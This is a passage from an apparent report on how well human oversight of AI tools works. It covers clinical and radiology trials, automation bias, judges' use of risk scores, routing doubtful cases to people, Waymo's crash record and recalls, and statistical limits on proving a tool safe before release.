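The physicians' overconfidence is more troubling. Those with the software were on average 57% confident in their leading diagnosis, but were right 33% of the time. The software didn't create this problem, since physicians with ordinary sources were overconfident too. The researchers also found signs that physicians relied on the software too much, and very few signs that they relied on it too little.

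Some of the same researchers had found a much better result with medical students. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, report that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with ordinary sources and the model alone. They also took longer, 505 seconds per case compared with 287. The two trials differed in too many other ways to show that checking works when people take their time.

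Members of the public have more trouble getting the right answer out of a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers gave people written medical scenarios and access to one of three language models. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used any other source they liked. A hospital could not have predicted this from a benchmark score for the model alone.

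All these trials used written cases, but *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers used a record system with or without a language model, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. ICT Health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* (2026) seems to describe the same trial, and reports better diagnoses and treatment plans but no demonstrable short-term gain in health. Many patients in primary care recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

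### Radiologists and the MASAI trial

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, but seeing the history did.

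The average combined two opposite effects, since AI help made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own, and they wrongly treated it as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, and the AI gives the same odds because of the same shadow. Multiplying them to get 16 to 1 would count the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to both.

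The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening is the most favourable large example of people and a tool working together. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

Hernström and colleagues published results for about 106,000 women in 2025. Radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading. False-positive rates were almost the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The extra cancers detected might have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, so the number of cancers that appeared between screenings mattered more. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 put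 this at 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that using fewer readings led to many more missed cancers.

Unlike in most of the other trials, the software in MASAI selected which images a second radiologist would read, as well as offering advice on every case. A person still looked at every image. The trial measured how the software and radiologists performed together, so it can't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists corrected. It also covers only one product in one country's screening programme, with radiologists who read mammograms all day.

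### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. People may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or do something wrong because the machine recommended it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

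| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the machine's suggestion was wrong, though they were looking directly at the evidence.

Automation bias can be a reasonable response to a heavy workload, not just laziness. A checker with 500 cases has to decide where to focus, and it makes sense to check a tool less closely when it has been right all week. But the checker is then less alert when the tool makes one of its rare errors.

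People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even without a tool. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage, so that screeners find something often enough to stay alert.

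If the same is true of people who check a tool, then d in the override formula falls as the tool improves. The table above assumed that the checker would still correct 60% of errors when the tool was 99% accurate. If that share fell to 30%, the checker could spoil only 0.3% of the right answers before doing more harm than good.

Strange errors are even rarer. If a doctor checks 40 cases a day from a tool that is 99% accurate, and one error in ten is strange, the doctor will see a strange error about once every 25 working days. A doctor who checks only where colleagues usually make mistakes may not look where the tool has failed, and so could miss evidence in plain view that would justify overriding it.

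*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a more encouraging field study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of American child-welfare workers who decided which reports to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was displayed incorrectly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them. The paper also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova with the opposite result, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. Whether people catch an error seems to depend a good deal on whether they have useful information of their own.

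### Judges and other officials

Judges show less sign of automation bias than many lawyers had feared. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used a sentencing tool. Its scores influenced the judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But judges used the scores less over time, and the public safety gains the designers had expected did not appear.

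Judges were particularly lenient with young defendants who had high scores. Those scores may have been accurate, since young people do reoffend more often, but many judges think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences relative to the tool's advice, which is harder to defend.

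In the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, judges' errors did not change significantly when they had the tool. This looks like a failure of the tool, but it also reflects mildly well on the judges. The tool did worse than unaided judges, so following it blindly would have added errors. The judges seem to have ignored or corrected enough of its bad advice to avoid that.

Older studies are a little more favourable to risk tools. A review of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found small reductions in jailing and reoffending after courts or other agencies adopted these tools. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

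College admissions officers also seem hard to sway with a model's score. Lee and colleagues built two models of about equal accuracy for a selective American university. More than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on which model was used. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. Showing officers the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

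The officers' judgement apparently kept arbitrary differences between the models from affecting decisions, which is reassuring for an applicant whom one model happens to rate too low. But officers who barely respond to a score's errors may also barely respond to its useful information, in which case there is little point in paying for the score.

### Oversight as false assurance

Many laws and official policies let a government agency use a predictive tool only if a person oversees it. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they fail to judge reliably when a tool is wrong. He also argued that requiring oversight can do harm by making a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt and by letting the agency and the vendor blame the clerk or judge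 who was supposed to catch the error.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using a tool, an agency would have to show that the tool is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the agency's justification.

The trials give his first objection considerable support, although the bird-watchers corrected most of the AI's errors and some child-welfare workers noticed bad scores. His second objection is about how institutions behave, which trials of individual doctors and judges can't test. Human involvement may also have other benefits, such as giving a defendant someone to argue with. But a right to be heard by a person doesn't guarantee that the person will catch the tool's mistakes, and a policy that promises they will needs evidence for it.

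Designers have proposed several ways to make checking work better, such as showing how uncertain the tool is. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found no significant effect from showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but other differences between the studies might account for this. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right. The radiologists in Agarwal's study did worse when they saw that the AI was unsure.

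Another proposal is to ask for the person's view before showing the tool's answer, so that they have to examine the case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 clinicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some clinicians gave their assessment first, and others saw the model's first. In both versions, the model then listed where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the model did, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources. The order made no significant difference, so the benefit probably came from something else in the design, such as the list of disagreements. The physicians in the Prof. Valmed trial also committed to an answer first, and many apparently still relied too much on the software.

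Asking first is useful even if it doesn't make people more careful. A hospital that records the doctor's first view, the tool's answer and the final decision can later calculate d and f for its own staff, which few organisations could do from the records they keep now.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

An organisation can accept a tool's answers when its confidence is high and send the remaining cases to a person, instead of having people check everything. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 40 of them are among the 200 cases it marks as doubtful. A person who is 90% accurate on those 200 makes 20 errors. The tool's other ten errors remain, so the total falls to 30 and accuracy rises from 95% to 97%.

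The result depends on how accurate the person is on the doubtful cases and on how many of the tool's errors those cases contain. If the person is only 75% accurate on the doubtful cases, which may well be hard for everybody, they make 50 errors, and overall accuracy falls to 94%. If the tool picks out doubtful cases no better than chance, and the 200 cases contain only ten of its errors, the 90%-accurate person still makes 20, and overall accuracy again falls to 94%.

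Sargeant and colleagues examine two versions of this idea in lending and criminal justice. In *selective abstention*, the tool withholds its prediction on doubtful cases and a person decides without it. In *selective friction*, the person still sees the prediction, with a warning that it is uncertain. Both measure uncertainty by entropy. If p is the tool's probability for one of two outcomes, this is

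H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. A threshold of 0.47 selects roughly the cases where p is between 10% and 90%.

Abstention makes sense only if the person judges these cases better alone than with the tool's help. Sargeant and colleagues think this is often untrue. A loan officer can't predict repayment any better than the model can, and loses whatever information the prediction contained. The doubtful cases also won't be spread evenly. A lender usually has fewer past records for minority applicants, so its model may be less certain about them. Of two people equally likely to repay, one could then get a quick decision while the other waits longer for a decision that depends more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction because of British equality law, but say they are unsure whether it leads to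 better decisions.

Some evidence suggests that dividing the work between people and AI helps. Only three experiments in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results, both against people alone and against whichever of people or AI did better alone. The MASAI trial, which allocated radiologists' time by risk, fits this pattern.

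Any scheme that uses the tool's own confidence to choose which cases people check is weakest against strange errors, because a tool misled by a shortcut may still report high confidence. GPT-5.1 was right less often about photographs when it reported the highest confidence than when it reported less. In the example, ten errors remained among the 800 cases that nobody checked. An organisation can also have people check a random sample of the confident cases, but a 5% sample of the 800 would contain 40 cases and, on average, half an error. People would have to check about 80 cases to come across one error on average, and they would still have to notice it.

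## Driverless cars: fewer serious crashes than people, and errors people rarely make

A driverless car steers and brakes on its own predictions many times a second, too fast for a person to approve each one, whereas a radiologist can overrule a tool before its answer reaches the patient. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

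### The crash record

In its own comparison with human drivers, Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any injury. Both figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

Waymo also gives each difference as a number of crashes, so readers can calculate the totals. If the 55 serious crashes avoided are 94.82% of the human figure, people would have had about 58 and Waymo had three. The published city rates imply that one of those three was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

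| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo's count | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 95% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 63 to 100 | 82% |
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 157 to 212 | 82% |

The exact Poisson intervals show which long-run averages could plausibly have produced each count. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 0.6 serious crashes, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more, and if it were 8.8, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Compared with the human figure of 58, those limits are reductions of 99% and 85%. The 95% figure is therefore less precise than it looks, but chance can't explain the gap. Three crashes would be compatible with no improvement only if the human figure were more than six times too high.

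Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference in their rate. It needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get one in time. The count of three could therefore rise, but with three more the reduction would still be about 90%.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and divides by the miles that people drove there. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed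 vehicles with the lower figure would make its record look much worse than it is.

The next step is to compare crash rates for driving in the same areas. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. The city's average is then three. A driverless fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of five. If that fleet has four crashes per million miles, its rate is higher than the city average but lower than that of people driving in the same places. Waymo reweights its benchmark like this, using small map areas. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

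Waymo corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which federal researchers estimate are 32% of all injury crashes. It divides the reported number by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark by almost half. Without this correction, people would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes people look slightly safer than they are on those measures.

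The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for judging how Waymo affects road safety now, but it doesn't show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive driver. A crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive. One of Waymo's insurance studies, with the reinsurer Swiss Re, partly addresses a related objection, that Waymo's cars are simply newer. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent-model human-driven cars.

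### What outsiders have found

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of the comparison in peer-reviewed journals, covering 7.1 million miles and then 56.7 million. Peer reviewers can check the method, but the company still writes the crash reports and counts the miles. Federal law requires Waymo to report crashes, and anyone can download the data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the federal reports alone can't support a comparison of risk, because they don't include the distance driven.

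The best outside analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Driverless-car companies must report even tiny scrapes, while people often don't, so *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for people, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly the company's own figure.

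The results varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is surprising because Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weaker result may be due to inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. That is plausible, because it is much harder to decide whether a person would have reported a dented bumper than a broken leg.

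The study is still a preprint. Its data end in December 2024 and cover nearly 50 million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's current total. Although the analysis is independent, much of its data comes from companies' own crash reports. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

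*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them. For human-driven cars the ratio is one to one. This fits Waymo's own breakdown, in which its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear ones, against an expected 169. A careful driver can more easily avoid hitting the car in front than being hit from behind.

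The estimated reduction in injury crashes should be somewhat lower, because Jang also found that about half of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger to hurt. Somebody was injured in 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger and 14% of those without, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. If every Waymo crash had been as likely to injure somebody as the crashes with passengers, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and its reduction would have been about 72%. This adjustment is rough because Jang's sample includes other companies, and trips with passengers may differ in route and time of day.

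Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. So although empty cars probably make Waymo's injury record look somewhat better, they can't account for most of the difference.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, close to students who were getting off. The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

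Waymo explained the fault that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. Cars running it slowed or stopped for school buses, but the software sometimes wrongly calculated that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

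This error is strange because hardly anyone would notice a school bus, stop for it, and then drive past its stop arm to get out of its way. People do pass school buses illegally. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in January 2026 in which six vehicles, five of them driven by people, passed the same stopped bus. But those drivers presumably didn't notice the signals or didn't want to wait. To protect children from careless drivers, a school might consider brighter lights or bigger fines, but neither would have fixed Waymo's prediction.

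Waymo installed a software fix in all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The recall didn't require garage visits because Waymo owns the cars and updates them remotely. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than people around school buses. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the district's lawyer had described one case in which the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

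On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a fix was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

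Even if most of the incidents happened after the fix, the weekly rate could have fallen. The faulty version was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period since then includes most of a school year. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in those nine weeks and 60 in the 35 school weeks afterwards. The weekly rate would have dropped from 4.4 to 1.7, or about 60%, and the rate per mile would have dropped further if the cars were also driving more each week. The fix would have helped considerably, though the cars would still have been breaking the law every week.

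Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds. Police can issue a citation only when somebody sees or films the violation, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A better measure would compare the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally with the share that human drivers pass illegally. Waymo could publish the figure for its own cars, since they record what they encounter.

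### What crash rates leave out

None of the known cases in which Waymo's cars failed to wait for a school bus caused a collision, so they aren't counted in the company's 3 serious crashes, 80 airbag crashes or 183 injury crashes. Breaking the crashes down by type doesn't reveal these violations either, because they weren't crashes.

The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. School officials documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. If each had carried a 1 in 500 chance of hitting a child, which most parents would think appalling, the chance of no collision in any of the 25 would still have been 95%. Waymo points out that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. That probably lowered the risk, but 25 violations are far too few to show how low it was.

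Injury figures include a crash that hurts someone even if the car reacted quickly, but they leave out a car driving past a bus with a student in the road if nobody is hurt. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica braked but struck a child, who had minor injuries, according to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

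### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it into a creek, SFist reports. Other Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in Austin.

The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and in May it recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads a car might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As a temporary remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

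People also drive into floodwater, and some drown, so the outcome itself isn't strange. They usually do it because they misjudge the depth or think they can get through. A person who recognised that the water might be impassable would be much less likely to carry on at a lower speed.

In both the flood and the school bus cases, the cars detected the danger and then did the wrong thing. Waymo's software could have scored very well on a test of recognising buses and water, and neither fault would have shown up. But stopping more readily would have its own drawbacks. SFist suggests that the flood fault was an over-correction for earlier versions that stopped in traffic because of small puddles. That is speculation, but Waymo does have to choose a threshold for stopping, as doctors have to choose one for ovarian tumours.

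### Remote staff and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars have no driver, but in unusual situations they can send a question to a remote worker, who replies with information or advice while the software continues to drive. The crash record therefore measures the software and these workers together. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) says that driverless taxi companies around the world use remote staff to varying degrees.

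Like other systems that send doubtful cases to people, this arrangement can fail when the person is wrong. In the January incident in Austin, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had been right to stop, and the worker's mistake led it to commit a violation. The recall involved a different failure, so even a perfect correction to the software's predictions might not have prevented this one.

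Remote staff can also receive more requests than they can answer promptly. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a person should, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. Waymo (2025) said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waited in the street for an answer and added to the congestion.

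Suppose ten workers can each answer two requests for help a minute, and the fleet normally sends eight a minute, so no car waits long. If a blackout raises the number to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. The system can fail this way even if the workers make no mistakes. There are enough of them when cars need help at different times and places, but not when a blackout makes every car need help at once.

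Some of the waiting cars blocked other driverless cars, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so staff might have had to free particular cars before others could move. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and sent the cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. It also announced an update to let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". The update should reduce the queue, but it removes some human checks because they had become a hazard.

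A licensed driver would hardly ever stop at a dark junction and wait several minutes for permission to continue. This is the clearest example of a strange error among the three failures, and it mostly causes traffic jams rather than crashes.

Official records make it hard to tell how much human help driverless cars get. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver in its federal crash reports, while its former rival Cruise entered "Remote". Selecting only the reports marked "None" would give 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote staff.

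### One fault in every car

On both recall forms, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. A human driver who misunderstands the school bus rule endangers the children on one route, but the August 2025 software put the same error in about 3,000 cars. The flood fault affected two generations of Waymo's system, in vehicles dating back to March 2022, and Waymo issued the recall only four years later.

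Sharing software also makes faults quicker to repair. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days in November 2025, faster than any city could retrain 3,000 drivers. But an update also introduced the school bus fault, through a change meant to improve predictions. The feature for making way for buses had not caused this problem before. A fleet's safety can therefore change from month to month, while Waymo's main figures combine driverless miles from every version of the software. The company says it evaluates each new release before using it, and that splitting the road data by version would leave too few miles for reliable comparisons.

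Shared faults also limit what can be concluded from the interval of 0.6 to 8.8. A Poisson interval assumes that crashes happen independently, which is roughly true of ordinary collisions in different cities. But a hidden fault might have a 1% chance each year of causing 100 serious crashes, perhaps in a rare kind of storm. It would add an average of one crash a year, but in 99 years out of 100 it would add none, and the fleet's record would show no sign of it. Waymo could drive many more ordinary miles without learning much about such a fault, because the evidence depends on how often its cars have driven in that kind of storm.

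## Deciding whether a tool may act without a human check

Suppose people make a mistake on 4% of cases, and each mistake does one unit of harm. A tool makes the same sort of mistake on 2% of cases, but on another 0.01% it makes a strange error that does 1,000 units of harm.

| | Ordinary errors | Rare errors | Expected harm per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% × 1 | none | 0.04 |
| Tool | 2% × 1 | 0.01% × 1,000 | 0.12 |

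The tool makes about half as many errors as people but does three times as much expected harm. Expected harm is the rate of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it does, added up over all kinds of error. If the rare error did 200 units of harm instead of 1,000, the tool and people would do equal expected harm.

About nine times in ten, a test of 1,000 cases would include none of the tool's rare errors (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.905), and the tool would look twice as good as people. The example is unfair to the tool in one respect, because it assumes people never make catastrophic errors, though surgeons sometimes operate on the wrong leg. A fair comparison has to count the worst errors on both sides.

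### What a clean test can rule out

If a tool fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it has no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is 5% when np is about 3. So if a tool handles n cases without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 cases without the rare error, it could still occur on up to 0.3% of cases. If each such error does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm could be as high as 3 units per case, 75 times the human figure. To show that the tool does no more harm than people, its developers would have to show that the rare error occurs on at most 0.002% of cases, which would take 150,000 cases without that error.

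Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take them about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Waymo had driven almost 275 million driverless miles by June 2026, but only because it had already put its cars into service.

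The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, but the failures of learned tools often cluster. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 100 hospitals, perhaps because of an unusual scanner, and spoils 1% of the images there. The average failure rate is 0.01%, as in the opening example. A test on 10,000 independent images would miss the fault 37% of the time. If the 10,000 images all come from five hospitals, the test will miss it about 95% of the time, because it can find the fault only if one of the five has that scanner. The sample size for this kind of fault is effectively five, and finding no failures at five hospitals can't rule out a fault that affects up to 45% of hospitals.

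The rule also applies only to the version of the tool that the developers tested. After an update, they need a reason to think the old cases still count as evidence.

### Tests before release and monitoring afterwards

Since no affordable test can rule out a very rare error, a careful organisation combines several steps that miss different things.

| Step | What it can reveal or do | What it misses |
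|---|---|---|
| Validation at outside sites | leaks and shortcuts that work only at the original site | shortcuts that work everywhere |
| Results by subgroup | high error rates in the groups somebody listed | groups nobody listed |
| Stress tests with altered inputs | reliance on markers, formats or wording | alterations nobody tried |
| Detection of unfamiliar cases | inputs unlike the training data | errors on cases that look familiar |
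| Abstention on doubtful cases | errors made with low confidence | confident errors |
| Silent trial beside current practice | broken data feeds, local differences, disagreements with staff | how staff will react to the output |
| Gradual release | common faults, before they reach everyone | harm that takes years to appear |
| Sampled audits | faults that recur | one-off errors |
| Appeals | errors that hurt people who know about them | errors that nobody affected notices |
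| Off switch | stops a fault that somebody has found | faults that nobody has found |

Measuring a tool's accuracy for a subgroup takes far more cases than most tests have. If a group makes up 2% of 1,000 test cases, it has 20 cases. Even if the tool is right about all 20, it could be wrong about 14% of the group as a whole.

A tool can abstain from doubtful cases only if it can detect them. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report that when their error detector flagged a prediction as a mistake, it was right 66% of the time for skin lesions and 49% of the time for prostate tissue. If a hospital sent the flagged prostate images to a pathologist, about half of that work would go to predictions that were already right. The extra review may be worthwhile. But even after automatic correction, the skin tool mistook benign lesions for malignant ones, or the reverse, in 9.6% of cases.

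A tool's probabilities can also match the outcomes for a whole population while being wrong for one group. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which withholding a tool's low-confidence answers lowered accuracy for the groups where it was already least accurate. This can happen when the tool's confidence is a poor guide to which answers about those groups are right, so withholding the doubtful ones removes right answers as well as wrong ones.

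In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases, but the staff deciding those cases don't see its output. They decide as usual, so the organisation gets an independent human answer for every case and can look for strange errors before they hurt anyone. A silent trial is probably the most useful step for the money. However, it cannot show what would have happened if staff had decided differently, such as how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

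Releasing a tool gradually limits the damage from faults that testing missed. At a failure rate of 0.01%, it would fail on average once in the first 10,000 cases and 100 times in a million. Pausing after 10,000 cases helps only if somebody recognises the failure in time, and a missed tumour might not come to light for two years.

An audit of a random 10% of cases will miss any single error nine times in ten. A fault has to occur 22 times before the sample has a 90% chance of including it. If the auditor notices only half of the errors in the sample, the fault has to occur 45 times before they have a 90% chance of noticing it.

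People can appeal an error only if they know about it. Someone falsely accused of fraud usually finds out, while a patient wrongly told that a scan is clear has no reason to complain. Switching a tool off requires another way to do the work, which an organisation may not have if it has dismissed the people who used to do it.

### An eye test and normal chest X-rays

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a test for eye disease caused by diabetes. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the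 photographs after a few hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, which graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin used to decide the correct answer.

The tool had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% the researchers had set in advance. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be somewhat below the 85% target. The tool gave a result for 96.1% of the people whose eyes it could have assessed, and gave no result for the rest because their photographs were too poor.

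Suppose 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease, close to the share in the trial. The tool would find 209 of them and miss 31. About 4% of the people it cleared would have the disease. Many doctors would accept that because follow-up reduces the harm an error can do. A patient with a positive result sees an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm. A patient with a negative result takes the test again in a year, and the disease usually develops slowly. This follow-up is a better reason to let the tool act alone than its accuracy is.

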